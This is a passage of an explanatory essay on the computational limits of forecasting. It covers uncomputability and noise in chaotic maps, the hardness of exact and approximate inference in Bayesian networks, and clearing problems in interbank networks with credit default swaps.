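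With a stable cycle, that is because the record eventually repeats. In the chaotic case, the program must determine on which side of 0.5 each value falls, which is hard only if the orbit comes extremely close to 0.5. For almost every such a, the orbit's distance from 0.5 at every step up to N is at least some constant divided by N². About 2N binary digits are therefore enough for the first N symbols, or little more than 2,000 for 1,000 symbols. A short list of comparisons with the start of the record then shows whether the pattern ever turns up. The program may have to be different for each a, so the theorem does not provide one method for the whole family.

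That theorem covers which patterns occur, not the long-run shares of time. In their 2025 paper, Rojas and Yampolsky left open how much work it takes to compute the long-run distribution for a typical a. They also asked whether uncomputable distributions become common in systems with more variables and more adjustable numbers. They see reasons to expect that they do, perhaps already for quadratic maps in two dimensions.

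The emergence of a system is the number of different distributions needed to describe its long-run behaviour, over all its starting points, to a given precision. *Emergence in dynamical systems* (2026) calls emergence high if this number grows faster than any polynomial as the precision improves, and notes that the number is a lower limit on the time and memory that a numerical approximation takes. It also conjectures that high emergence is typical of many classes of smooth systems. *Low emergence in one-dimensional dynamics* (2026) finds that behaviour in one dimension is in general not highly complex, although Hofbauer and Keller's work implies that the logistic family contains exceptions. Even if the conjecture is true, each of a system's many long-run distributions could still be computable, so the question about higher dimensions remains open.

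### Moving objects that act as computers

Moore (1990) showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that a system with only three degrees of freedom, such as a single particle moving through a landscape of forces, can act as a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and can run any program. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region can then depend on whether some program ever halts. Unlike chaos alone, this makes almost every question about the particle's long-run motion undecidable, even for someone who knows its exact starting position and velocity.

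A simplified version of the encoding uses two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 1. The binary digits of x are the symbols on the tape from the machine's current cell rightwards, and the digits of y are the symbols to the left. To move the machine one cell to the right, a simple rule doubles x and drops the digit that passes the binary point, then halves y and inserts the dropped digit at the front. To write a symbol, the rule changes the digit before inserting it. Since x and y are the coordinates of a point in a square, the rule carries out a computation by moving that point.

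Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, as calling limitations of this kind "inviolable". That is true of the mathematics, but the encoding requires perfect precision, because the symbol 100 cells away from the machine is stored in the hundredth binary digit of a position. If the square is a metre wide, that digit corresponds to about 10^-30 metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus, so even a tiny random disturbance would destroy it.

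### What random noise does

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved three theorems about what happens in the long run when every step includes a small random disturbance. The state moves from x to f(x), as before, and then scatters around f(x) by an amount of typical size ε.

Theorem A shows that noise makes the long-run odds computable. It covers any computable map on a bounded region, in any finite number of dimensions, with noise that is equally likely to move the state anywhere within a distance ε. For almost every ε, a program can compute each distribution that the noisy system may settle into. The theorem gives no useful running time, because its algorithm searches through finer and finer grids until it has separated the regions where the system can end up. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that this search is extremely wasteful.

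If there is only one long-run distribution and f can be computed in polynomial time, then by Theorem B a program can compute that distribution to within α in time polynomial in 1/α. If the time grew as 1/α², for example, each extra decimal digit of accuracy would take 100 times as long. The program divides the space into small cells, estimates the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and solves for the distribution that these moves leave unchanged.

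Theorem C gives a much better time bound when the kicks follow a bell curve and f satisfies a further technical condition that lets a program compute certain integrals quickly. For a precision δ finer than the noise, the time is polynomial in log(1/δ), which is roughly the number of digits. If the time grew as the cube of the number of digits, doubling the digits would take only eight times as long. The program can use the same cells for any number of digits, because a bell curve smooths out all detail much finer than its own width. Inside each cell, a short formula describes the distribution, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

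The reason for the change is easiest to see in Rojas and Yampolsky's construction, which relies on longer and longer visits to unstable periodic orbits. For each longer visit, x must land closer to the orbit. With kicks of size 0.001, x can't stay much closer to an orbit than 0.001. If its distance from the orbit doubles on each circuit, x will usually have left after about ten circuits, however carefully someone chose a. The late digits of a also stop mattering, since a change in the hundredth decimal place moves x by far less than the kicks do. If a program halts after 10^100 steps, that no longer has a usable effect on the time shares.

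Adding noise also gives the forecaster a rule for when to stop, which the map without noise did not guarantee. A bell curve is above zero everywhere, so from any state the next kick has at least some small chance of reaching any region. Two simulations that begin in different places therefore become statistically more alike, and the difference between them shrinks by at least a fixed percentage with each step. If it shrinks by 10% per step, it falls from 100% to below 1% within 44 steps, and the forecaster can calculate this before starting.

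Another explanation is that noise reduces the number of candidate distributions. Galatolo and colleagues showed that if a computable system on a bounded region has only one distribution that its motion leaves unchanged, a program can find it by eliminating all the others. Rojas and Yampolsky's maps have infinitely many such distributions, since every periodic orbit has its own, and elimination therefore never isolates the right one. With noise, only finitely many remain, and they occupy separate regions.

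The noisy map is a different system, however, and its long-run distribution need not resemble that of the noise-free map. A program could compute the noisy distribution for ever smaller ε, but no program could turn the results into the noise-free answer, because that would contradict Rojas and Yampolsky's theorem. This hardly matters to someone forecasting a real system, which always has some noise. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise removes every kind of uncomputability in systems with finitely many variables. An ordinary computer resists noise very well, but to run every possible program it would need unlimited storage, and therefore infinitely many variables.

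### Memory as a limit on long-run difficulty

A quantity that is computable in principle can still be impractical to compute. To measure this remaining difficulty, *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) introduced the memory of a system, the most information that its state can carry from one moment to the next. Formally, memory is the maximum mutual information between successive states, where mutual information is the number of bits that either state reveals about the other.

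For one variable between 0 and 1, the memory is about log₂(1/ε) bits. Knowing the previous state narrows the possible range of x from a width of 1 to about ε. With ε = 0.001, the range is 1,000 times narrower, so the memory is about 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,000 states despite the noise. A more exact formula for bell-curve noise subtracts about 2 bits because neighbouring bell curves overlap, which leaves roughly 8 bits. This formula follows from a proof in *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2018).

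The original Church-Turing thesis holds that no physical device can compute anything that a computer program cannot. The space-bounded version adds that a system with s bits of memory, even if it runs forever, can solve only problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in s. A machine with s bits has at most 2^s states, so if it follows fixed rules, it must halt or start repeating itself within 2^s steps (1,024 steps for 10 bits). If the machine makes random choices, a table of the probabilities of moving between its 2^s states determines its long-run distribution.

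This is a postulate about physics, and Braverman and colleagues concede that an artificial system can violate the version about simulation, for example if the noise follows a rule that is itself very hard to compute. But they prove that for bell-curve noise in one dimension, if the map is simple to compute, a program can find the long-run distribution using memory polynomial in log(1/ε), plus a small amount that depends on the precision.

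The proof's general bound on how long the system takes to forget its starting state is on the order of e^(1/ε²) steps, which is e^1,000,000 for ε = 0.001. A program can avoid simulating each step by starting with a table of the probabilities for one step. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, multiplying the result by itself gives those for four, and about 1.4 million such multiplications cover all the steps. That many multiplications would take too much memory, so Braverman and colleagues found a much shorter formula that gives nearly the same final table.

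They also proved that the memory limit is close to the best possible, by constructing a noisy map that simulates a computer. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many small pieces, each representing a state of the computer and the number of steps taken so far. The map sends each piece to the middle of the piece that represents the next state, and the noise is so weak that it almost never moves x into the wrong piece. If the computation ends in "yes", x spends many steps in the upper half of the interval before starting again, which amounts to at least a third of its time. If the computation ends in "no", x starts again at once and spends almost no time there.

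This kind of hardness is in one way more serious than uncomputability, because it affects even rough answers. In Rojas and Yampolsky's maps, a rough answer depends on only a few programs. Here, just telling a probability of a third from one of nearly zero is as hard as any problem that a computer with about log(1/ε) bits of memory can solve.

For a single variable with realistic noise, the limit makes the long-run odds easy to compute, since a computer can handle a table of 1,000 states in seconds. But if a system has 100 variables that each carry about 10 bits, it has a memory of about 1,000 bits and can be in 2^1000 distinguishable states, or about 10^301, which is too many to list in a table. That figure is an extrapolation from the one-dimensional formula, and it assumes that the noise acts on each variable separately and that the variables can take any combination of values. Braverman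 and colleagues do outline an extension to d dimensions, in which the number of distinguishable states grows as (1/ε)^d. In many real systems, however, the variables constrain one another, which makes the memory smaller.

A noisy system with many variables can use its memory the way a computer chip does. Suppose each of the 100 variables stores a bit as a value near 0 or near 1, and every step of the map pushes the values back towards 0 or 1 while carrying out a calculation. Kicks of size 0.001 are 500 times smaller than the distance to the halfway point, so the chance that one flips a given bit is less than one in 10^50,000 per step. The noise makes the long run computable in principle but hardly interferes with the calculation.

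The larger system's state is a thousand bits, which fit into 125 bytes, but a table of its 2^1000 possible states would not fit into any computer. Braverman and colleagues' method avoids storing the table by recalculating entries whenever it needs them, which saves memory but takes more time. Problems of this kind belong to PSPACE, the class that limits memory but not time. As its title states, *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) places a related question in the same class, namely which states a system can reach from which others. Most complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, although nobody has proved it. Noise therefore guarantees that a program can compute the long-run behavior of a large system, but probably not that it can do so in a reasonable time.

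Whether this matters to a forecaster depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the system. If that happens within a million steps, simulations of a few million steps will reveal the long-run distribution, however many variables there are. If it takes 2^1000 steps, the distribution may be intractable, but it also describes a time the system will never reach. A system that has taken one step every nanosecond since the Big Bang has taken fewer than 2^89. The risk is mistaking the second kind of system for the first, because averages can look settled for a very long time before they shift.

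## Belief networks: the cost of updating on evidence

Simulations of pinball or an animal population run forwards, from a starting state to its effects. Conditioning works backwards from effects to causes, for example from a jump in the town's river gauge to a failed sluice upstream.

Computer scientists have mostly studied this kind of reasoning in belief networks, or Bayesian networks. The variables in a belief network are the things a forecaster is uncertain about. Arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and following them never leads back to the starting variable. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

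### A network small enough to work out by hand

Suppose that heavy rain has a probability of 0.1, a failed sluice has a probability of 0.01, and neither influences the other. Both have arrows to a third variable, a jump in the gauge. The third column below is the gauge's conditional probability table, and the last column gives the probability, found by multiplication, that each combination of rain and sluice states occurs together with a jump.

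| Heavy rain | Sluice failed | Probability of a jump | Combination and jump together |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.001 | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.000891 |
| yes | no | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.0198 |
| no | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0081 |
| yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.00095 |

The last column adds up to 0.0297, the probability of a jump from any cause. The two rows with a failed sluice contribute 0.00905 of that, so the probability that the sluice has failed, given the jump, is 0.00905/0.0297, or about 30%, up from 1% before the jump. If the forecaster then sees heavy rain, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability falls to 4.6%. If the sky is clear, it rises to 90%.

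Rain and the sluice were independent until the gauge jumped. Now learning about one changes the odds of the other, because they are competing explanations for the jump. In a large network, evidence can make hundreds of variables depend on each other in this way.

The tables for a network of 40 yes/no variables, each with at most three parents, need no more than 320 numbers. But the variables have about 1.1 trillion combinations of values, and the calculation by hand needs a row for every combination, so each extra variable doubles the work.

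### A logic puzzle in the form of a network

Belief networks can represent 3-SAT, a puzzle about switches. One example has four switches and two rules. Rule A requires that switch 1 be on, switch 2 be on, or switch 3 be off. Rule B requires that switch 2 be off, switch 3 be on, or switch 4 be on.

In the network, each switch is a variable without parents that is on with probability 1/2. Each rule is a variable with arrows from its three switches. The table for rule A has eight rows, one for each setting of its switches. The probability that the rule holds is 0 in the row where switches 1 and 2 are off and switch 3 is on, and 1 in the other seven. The output is a final variable that is true exactly when both rules hold. Rule A fails in two of the 16 settings of all the switches and rule B fails in two others, so the output is true with probability 12/16, or 75%.

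A longer puzzle needs a chain of extra variables, each combining the result so far with one more rule, so that no table has more than eight rows. A puzzle with 100 switches and 400 rules becomes a network of 899 variables, which a computer can write down almost instantly.

The output has a probability above zero exactly when some setting obeys every rule. Deciding whether the probability is above zero is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, which is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). In 1990 Gregory Cooper used an encoding of this kind to prove that exact inference, the calculation of probabilities from a belief network, is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) summarizes this result and those that followed in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

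The exact probability also gives the number of solutions (here 75% of 16, or 12), so exact inference is #P-hard. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If no rule calls for a switch to be off, turning every switch on solves the puzzle, but *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1996) proves that even approximately counting the solutions of such puzzles is intractable.

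### How evidence changes the difficulty of an estimate

Most forecasters would settle for an approximate probability. Whether this is easier to compute than an exact one depends on how they measure the error and whether they have observed any evidence.

With no evidence to update on, forward sampling works as well as it does for pinball. The forecaster randomly draws values for the variables without parents, then follows the arrows to draw the rest. Again, 18,400 runs give an absolute error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence.

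Guaranteeing a relative error, such as 10% of the true value, however, requires distinguishing a probability of zero from a probability of 2^-100, which is as hard as 3-SAT. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, therefore concludes that this kind of estimate is NP-hard however large the permitted error factor. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of simulation runs needed is inversely proportional to the unknown probability, so it is NP-hard even to tell whether that number is finite.

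Once the forecaster conditions on evidence, guaranteeing a small absolute error becomes hard too. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. According to Kwisthout, their proof holds even for networks with only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any smaller fixed error on every network.

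For example, suppose a warning light depends on 40 switches, each set by a fair coin toss. Of these, 29 belong to a puzzle, ten are spare, and one is a mode switch. When the mode switch is on, the light comes on if the 29 puzzle switches obey every rule of the puzzle. When the mode switch is off, the light comes on only if all the other 39 switches are on. Someone sees the light on and wants to know how likely it is that the mode switch is on.

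If the puzzle has no solution, only one setting of the 40 switches can have lit the light, and the mode switch is off in that setting, so the probability that the mode switch is on is 0%. If the puzzle has a solution, the spare switches can take any of 1,024 positions alongside it, so at least 1,024 settings with the mode switch on could have lit the light. Only one setting with it off could have done so, which makes the probability at least 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. An estimate within 49 percentage points of the true probability is therefore enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

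The simplest way to condition by simulation is rejection sampling, in which the forecaster runs the network forwards and discards every run that is inconsistent with the evidence. If the puzzle has no solution, the light comes on with probability 2^-40, and the forecaster discards about 1.1 trillion runs for each one kept. At a million runs per second, the forecaster would get one usable run every 13 days and need about 640 years to collect 18,400. Trying all 537 million settings of the puzzle's 29 switches would be far quicker, but neither method is feasible with 129 switches.

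In the river example, by contrast, a jump in the gauge has a probability of about 3%. Rejection sampling keeps one run in 34, so it needs about 620,000 runs to collect 18,400 usable ones, which takes a computer less than a second. Kwisthout notes that the number of runs depends on the probability of the evidence, so conditioning on reasonably common evidence is still easy.

Evidence can also be rare when no single reading is surprising. If forty independent yes/no readings are each equally likely to go either way, any particular set of results has probability 2^-40. The more a forecaster observes, the less likely a simulated run is to match all the observations.

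The probability of a hypothesis given evidence can be estimated by dividing the probability of the hypothesis and evidence together by the probability of the evidence, but only if the estimates of both have small relative error. Pradhan and Dagum point out in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (1996) that absolute estimates are useless for this. If both probabilities are below one in a trillion, zero is an excellent absolute estimate of each, but their ratio can't be calculated from two zeros. Two estimates that are each within 10% of the true value would give a ratio within about 21%, but such estimates are hard to get.

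In the worst case, the difficulty of inference is therefore as follows.

| Accuracy required | Without evidence | Given evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Fixed number of percentage points | easy by forward sampling | NP-hard |
| Fixed percentage of the true value | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Lawrence's last step holds for conditioning in a strong form. Quantifying the uncertainty can be intractable even when the network is finite, the forecaster knows every number in it, and the question doesn't involve an unlimited run or require high accuracy. How much this matters depends on whether real networks resemble the puzzle.

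### Networks with low treewidth

Listing every combination of values often repeats the same work. Suppose 100 yes/no variables form a chain, each with an arrow only to the next. A full list has 2^100 rows. But the second variable depends only on the first, so a forecaster can calculate its probabilities with four multiplications, drop the first variable and move on to the third. The whole chain takes about 400 multiplications. Evidence at the far end adds little work, because the forecaster can work back along the chain in the same way.

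Loops make this harder because the forecaster must consider several variables together. The treewidth of a network measures how many. One finds it by replacing the arrows with plain links, linking any two parents of the same variable, and then adding links until every loop of four or more variables has a link across it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to each other, when the added links are chosen to keep that group as small as possible. A chain has a treewidth of 1, and a ring of four variables has a treewidth of 2 because one diagonal splits it into two triangles.

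The junction-tree method uses these groups to calculate exact probabilities, with or without evidence. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) describes its running time as polynomial in the size of the network but exponential in the treewidth. A square grid of 400 yes/no variables has a treewidth of 20, so the largest table has about 2^21 (two million) entries, while the full list has 2^400 rows. At a treewidth of 150, the largest table would have about 3 × 10^45 entries.

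Finding the best way to add the links is NP-hard, but a fairly good way is enough. Becker and Geiger (2001) devised an algorithm that adds links so that the largest group is at most 3.67 times its minimum possible size. If that minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, say from 10 in a network of 1,000 to 20 in a network of a million, inference with their algorithm takes polynomial time.

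Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked whether some other feature of the wiring could make inference easy in networks with high treewidth. They studied networks with plain links instead of arrows and concluded that none could. However simple a family of networks looks, if its treewidth grows without limit, some choice of probabilities makes inference take more than polynomial time in the treewidth. They assumed a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP, as well as a hypothesis about grids inside large networks that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. (Their sharper estimates of the running time assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and lost that support in October 2026.)

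The theorem applies to methods that must work for any probabilities. A forecaster may still be able to update a high-treewidth network efficiently if the particular probabilities in its tables make the computation easier.

### Networks without extreme probabilities

Apart from the coin tosses, the tables in the puzzle network contain only zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, showed that such extreme probabilities are a large part of the problem. They measured extremity by the local variance bound, which is the largest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's table gives to any one value. The ratio is 0.95/0.001, or 950, for the river gauge and infinite for the rules of the puzzle.

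If the forecaster observes or asks about only a few variables, and this ratio is limited for those variables, sampling can achieve any fixed relative error in polynomial time. Huggins concludes that determinism makes the problem hard, since a network whose variables are all properly random cannot encode a logic puzzle.

That lesson holds only when there are few observations. Pradhan and Dagum give a worst-case number of runs that is proportional to Γ^k, where Γ is the ratio and k is the number of variables observed or asked about. With a ratio of 4, one observation and one question, about 24,000 runs are enough for a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence. With 19 observations and one question, the number rises to 1.6 quadrillion. Many weak observations can together be strong evidence. If each of 20 independent sensors is twice as likely to give its reading when the sluice has failed as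 when it hasn't, together they multiply the odds of failure by about a million, so they act like one nearly infallible sensor. According to Kwisthout, Dagum and Luby proved that with no limit on the number of observations, even the absolute error is NP-hard to control for any ratio above 1.

The worst-case figure is often far higher than necessary, so Pradhan and Dagum tested a method that determines the number of runs during the simulation. They started from likelihood weighting, which draws only the unobserved variables and weights each run by how probable it makes the evidence. For the river, a run with rain and a sound sluice has a weight of 0.2, and a run with a failed sluice and no rain has a weight of 0.9. Their version also fixes the hypothesis in advance instead of leaving it to chance. It divides each weight by the largest possible weight and stops when the total passes a threshold,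 which is about 4,450 for a 5% relative error with 95% confidence. The simulation takes longer if most runs make the evidence improbable, because the total grows slowly.

They tried this on a medical network with 146 variables, small enough to calculate the true answers. The 65 simulated patients had an average of 34.5 findings each, and in more than a tenth of the cases the findings had a joint probability of around one in 100 million or less. Ordinary likelihood weighting was off from the true probability of a disease by an average of 30% after 50,000 runs and 17% after 100,000. The new method was off by about 2%, using about 80,000 runs on average. In about one case in nine its error was above 5%, nearly always because it reached the limit on runs long before the threshold.

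No such refinement solves the problem that strict logical rules create for sampling. In the warning-light network, every run gets a weight of 0 or 1, which is equivalent to rejection sampling. *Measuring the Hardness of Stochastic Sampling on Bayesian Networks with Deterministic Causalities* (2012) examines importance sampling, which draws likely explanations more often and corrects for it. The paper proves that, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, every tractable form of importance sampling can fail to produce enough usable runs in polynomial time on some networks with strict logical rules.

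### Methods that work without a guarantee

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids discarding runs. The forecaster starts with any state of the network that agrees with the evidence, then repeatedly picks an unobserved variable and redraws its value with probabilities that depend on the current values of the variables around it. In the long run, the share of time spent in each state equals its probability given the evidence.

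As with the logistic map, it is hard to know how long the simulation must run. In the warning-light network, two settings that turn the light on may differ in many switches, and moving between them one switch at a time would mean passing through settings in which it is off. The simulation can't enter those settings, so it may never leave the region where it began. Successive states also resemble each other, and Pradhan and Dagum note that this makes the error hard to estimate.

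Dagum and Chavez proved a guarantee for one such method, provided that the variables influence each other weakly. For each variable, they take the ratio of its highest to its lowest probability as its unobserved parents vary, then multiply these ratios across the network. The running time grows with the fourth power of the product. For 100 variables with ratios of 1.01, the product is 2.7 and its fourth power is about 55. With ratios of 1.1, the fourth power is about 4 × 10^16. Extra observations help, because a variable whose parents are all known no longer increases the product.

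Variational methods replace the network with a simpler one and adjust it to resemble the original as closely as possible. Jaakkola and Jordan's *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999) develops one for QMR-DT, a diagnostic network that links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. In a set of difficult hospital cases, the largest group of variables in the junction-tree method had a median size of 151.5. An exact algorithm designed for this network would have taken an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time.

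Findings that are present make the computation hard. QMR-DT assumes that each disease a patient has gets an independent chance to cause a finding. A finding is absent only if every one of those chances fails, so the probability of its absence is a product with one factor per disease. This product is easy to compute with because each disease can be treated separately. The probability that a finding is present is 1 minus the product, which has two terms. The median case has 36 present findings, and multiplying out their 36 two-term expressions gives 2^36 terms, or about 69 billion.

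Jaakkola and Jordan write the product as e^(−x), where x is a sum of contributions from the diseases. They then replace 1 − e^(−x) with e^(ξx − c), where ξ is adjustable and c depends on ξ. The replacement is never smaller than the original and equals it at one value of x. Its exponent is again a sum, so it splits into one factor per disease, and a finding that is present becomes as easy to handle as one that is absent. They choose each ξ to make the bound as tight as possible.

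Bounding each term does not guarantee that the final probability of a disease is accurate. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes variational inference as a best-effort method that may work badly in some cases. The chapter also notes that the hardness theorems describe worst cases, and that networks often have structure that a program can exploit.

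Jaakkola and Jordan similarly argue that exact and approximate inference need not be equally hard in practice, even though both are NP-hard. They compare inference to fluid mechanics, where engineers cannot solve most problems exactly but their approximations work well for large classes of flows.

The reply is fair, since a theorem that some networks are hard doesn't show that a particular hospital's network is. But QMR-DT shows that exact inference can fail on a network that people built for practical use, with no logic puzzle encoded in it. A method without a guarantee also needs some other check. Pradhan and Dagum could measure their errors because they had the exact answers, but there were no exact answers for the harder QMR-DT cases.

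Fast programs for solving logic puzzles offer another practical route. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, shows that approximate counting to within a chosen factor, with a small chance of failure, becomes tractable given a way to solve any NP problem on demand. Contrary to common belief, several other popular relaxations remain intractable even then. Real solvers handle many large puzzles quickly, but not all.

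### Simplifying the model in advance

A forecaster who expects many questions might do one slow computation at the start, converting the network into a simpler model that answers each question quickly. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, studied the limits of this approach. They considered any model with tractable marginals, meaning that it can quickly compute the probability that some of its variables take given values, whatever the values of the others. They measured the model's error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the original network assign to the same event.

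They proved that finding such a model within a distance of less than 1/4 is NP-hard in general. Their proof resembles the warning-light example without the spare switches. The original distribution gives equal probability to every setting that turns on the light. If the puzzle has no solution, the mode switch is certainly off, and the simple model must give it a probability below 1/4 of being on. If the puzzle has a solution, the true probability that the switch is on is at least 1/2, and the model's must be above 1/4. Reading this probability off the model therefore shows whether the puzzle has a solution, so the hard computation is now in converting the original distribution into the simple model.

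The theorem assumes that P and NP differ and that the method must work for any distribution, including ones that already have difficult evidence built in. For a narrower family of models, in which the single most likely state can also be found quickly, Leland and Choi proved without relying on any conjecture that some distributions require an exponentially large model. They also warn that a model can be close to the true distribution overall and still be badly wrong about rare events. A model within a distance of 0.01 may give a one-in-a-million flood a probability of zero or nearly 1%.

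### Proving limits on a probability

*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) gives an efficient method for calculating a range that a probability must fall in, which is less demanding than finding its exact value. The method takes general statements about whole classes of objects, and it works even if nobody has a full list of the objects.

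Suppose that for every river with a sluice, a failure makes the gauge jump with a probability of at least 90%, and that a particular sluice has failed with a probability of at least 1%. Let S be 1 if that sluice has failed and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if its river's gauge jumps and 0 otherwise. The average of S × G is then at least 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. G − S × G equals the square of G(1 − S), so its average cannot be negative. The average of G, which is the probability of a jump, is therefore at least 0.9%. The two statements imply no upper limit below 100%.

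Ge and colleagues automate the search for proofs that combine squares in this way. A proof's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in it, counting repeats. In this example, the degree is four. With 100 yes/no variables, the search then involves about 4.1 million products of up to four different variables, compared with 2^100 if products could be any length. When the degree is fixed, and so is the number of placeholders such as "every river" in each statement, the search takes polynomial time and finds the tightest limits that such proofs can establish.

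This is compatible with Dagum and Luby's theorem because the forecaster does not know in advance what degree a problem needs. The degree can be as high as the number of variables, in which case the search takes exponential time. At a lower degree the limits are still correct but may be too wide to use. The method also cannot express that two variables are independent. The hand calculation assumed that rain and sluice failures were independent, but limits from this method must allow for the possibility that sluices fail mainly in storms.

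## Bank networks: the cost of bounding the worst loss

In a banking network, contracts specify who owes what to whom, and bankruptcy law specifies what happens when someone can't pay. A regulator with copies of all the contracts would therefore know this system far better than anyone knows a river. If the regulator still couldn't work out how much damage a shock might do, the obstacle would be the difficulty of the computation rather than missing information.

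### How a default spreads

The standard model comes from *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001). Each bank has assets outside the network, such as mortgages, and debts to other banks. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it defaults, and its creditors share everything it has in proportion to what it owes them. Each bank therefore pays either its total debts or its outside assets plus the payments it receives, whichever is smaller. Since debts often form cycles, all the payments have to be calculated together.

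Here is a network of three banks, with amounts in millions.

| Bank | Outside assets | Debt to another bank | Debt due from another bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 to B | 60 from C |
| B | 5 | 90 to C | 100 from A |
| C | 0 | 60 to A | 90 from B |

At first every bank can pay. Then A's mortgages lose 30. Even if C pays in full, A has only 20 + 60 = 80, so it defaults and pays B 80 instead of 100. B now has 85 and owes 90, so it defaults too, although it held none of the bad mortgages. C receives 85 and pays its 60 in full. The payments of 80, 85 and 60 satisfy the rule for all three banks, and no other payments do.

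In any network, Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm starts by assuming that every bank pays in full. It stops when a round finds no new defaults, so n banks need at most n rounds of solving linear equations. Eisenberg and Noe proved that consistent payments always exist and, under mild conditions, are unique.

In this example, default moves the loss around without adding to it. Before the shock, the owners of A, B and C would have had 10, 15 and 30 left after paying their debts. Afterwards they have 0, 0 and 25, a total loss of 30. Real failures also bring legal fees and forced sales, and these default costs may allow several consistent outcomes, for example if each of two banks can pay only when the other does. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for the outcomes with the highest and lowest payments, so a regulator can compute both ends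 of the range. The algorithms rely on the fact that receiving more never makes a bank pay less.

Forward sampling can therefore estimate the average loss in a network of ordinary debts. By the formula used for pinball, working out the payments after 18,400 random shocks gives an estimate whose error is, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the largest possible loss. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) describes a European Central Bank framework that solves a similar problem many thousands of times in this kind of simulation.

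### When one bank gains from another's failure

A credit default swap is a contract that pays its holder if some other bank fails. The swap pays more when the failed bank pays less of its debts. With these swaps, a bank may receive more because another bank has paid less, so Eisenberg and Noe's method no longer works.

Suppose that default costs use up whatever a failing bank has left, so it pays its creditors nothing. Bank X owes bank Y 1 million, and X's only asset is a swap that pays 1 million if Y fails. Y owes a pension fund 1 million, and Y's only asset is the debt from X. If X pays Y, then Y can pay the fund, so the swap pays nothing and X has no money to pay Y. If X fails, then Y fails too, so the swap pays out and X can pay Y. No set of payments is therefore consistent. Without default costs, there is a consistent solution in which each bank pays half of what it owes.

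Swaps can also produce more than one solution. If X and Y each owe 1 million to outsiders, and each one's only asset is a swap on the other, then one survives and the other fails. The contracts do not determine which, so no amount of computing can settle it. *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* (Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby, 2024) notes that networks with swaps typically have multiple solutions.

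These small networks are enough to build a logic puzzle. The pair with two solutions acts as an on/off switch. A bank that owes 1 million and holds swaps of 1 million on two other banks fails only if both of them pay. It therefore acts as a logic gate, and gates of this type can form any logical circuit. If the last bank in such a circuit owes 1 million to bank X from the contradictory network above, then X can pay Y without the swap whenever the last bank pays, and the contradiction disappears. The whole network has a consistent solution exactly when some setting of the switches makes the last bank pay.

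Schuldenzucker and colleagues used a more robust version of this construction to prove that it is NP-complete to tell networks that have a solution from networks that do not have even an approximate one. The problem is therefore intractable if P and NP are different, an assumption that the discoveries of 2026 have not disproved.

If there are no default costs, a solution always exists, but finding it can still be hard. *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (2023) gives a six-bank example in which one bank pays a share 1 − √c of its debts, where c depends on the banks' outside assets. If c is 1/2, the share is an irrational number, 0.2928..., so a regulator can only approximate it. Schuldenzucker and colleagues proved that finding an approximation is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. This class contains the search problems that amount to following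 a line, possibly an exponentially long one, from a known starting point to an end, given only a rule for finding each point's neighbours.

Even a very rough approximation can be hard to find. Čertík (2026), in *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, allows the share of its debts that each bank pays to differ by some error from the share that its incoming money implies. The problem is PPAD-hard for errors below about 25 percentage points, and a polynomial-time algorithm solves it for errors above about 28. At 50 points it is trivial, because one can answer "half" for every bank whose solvency is in doubt.

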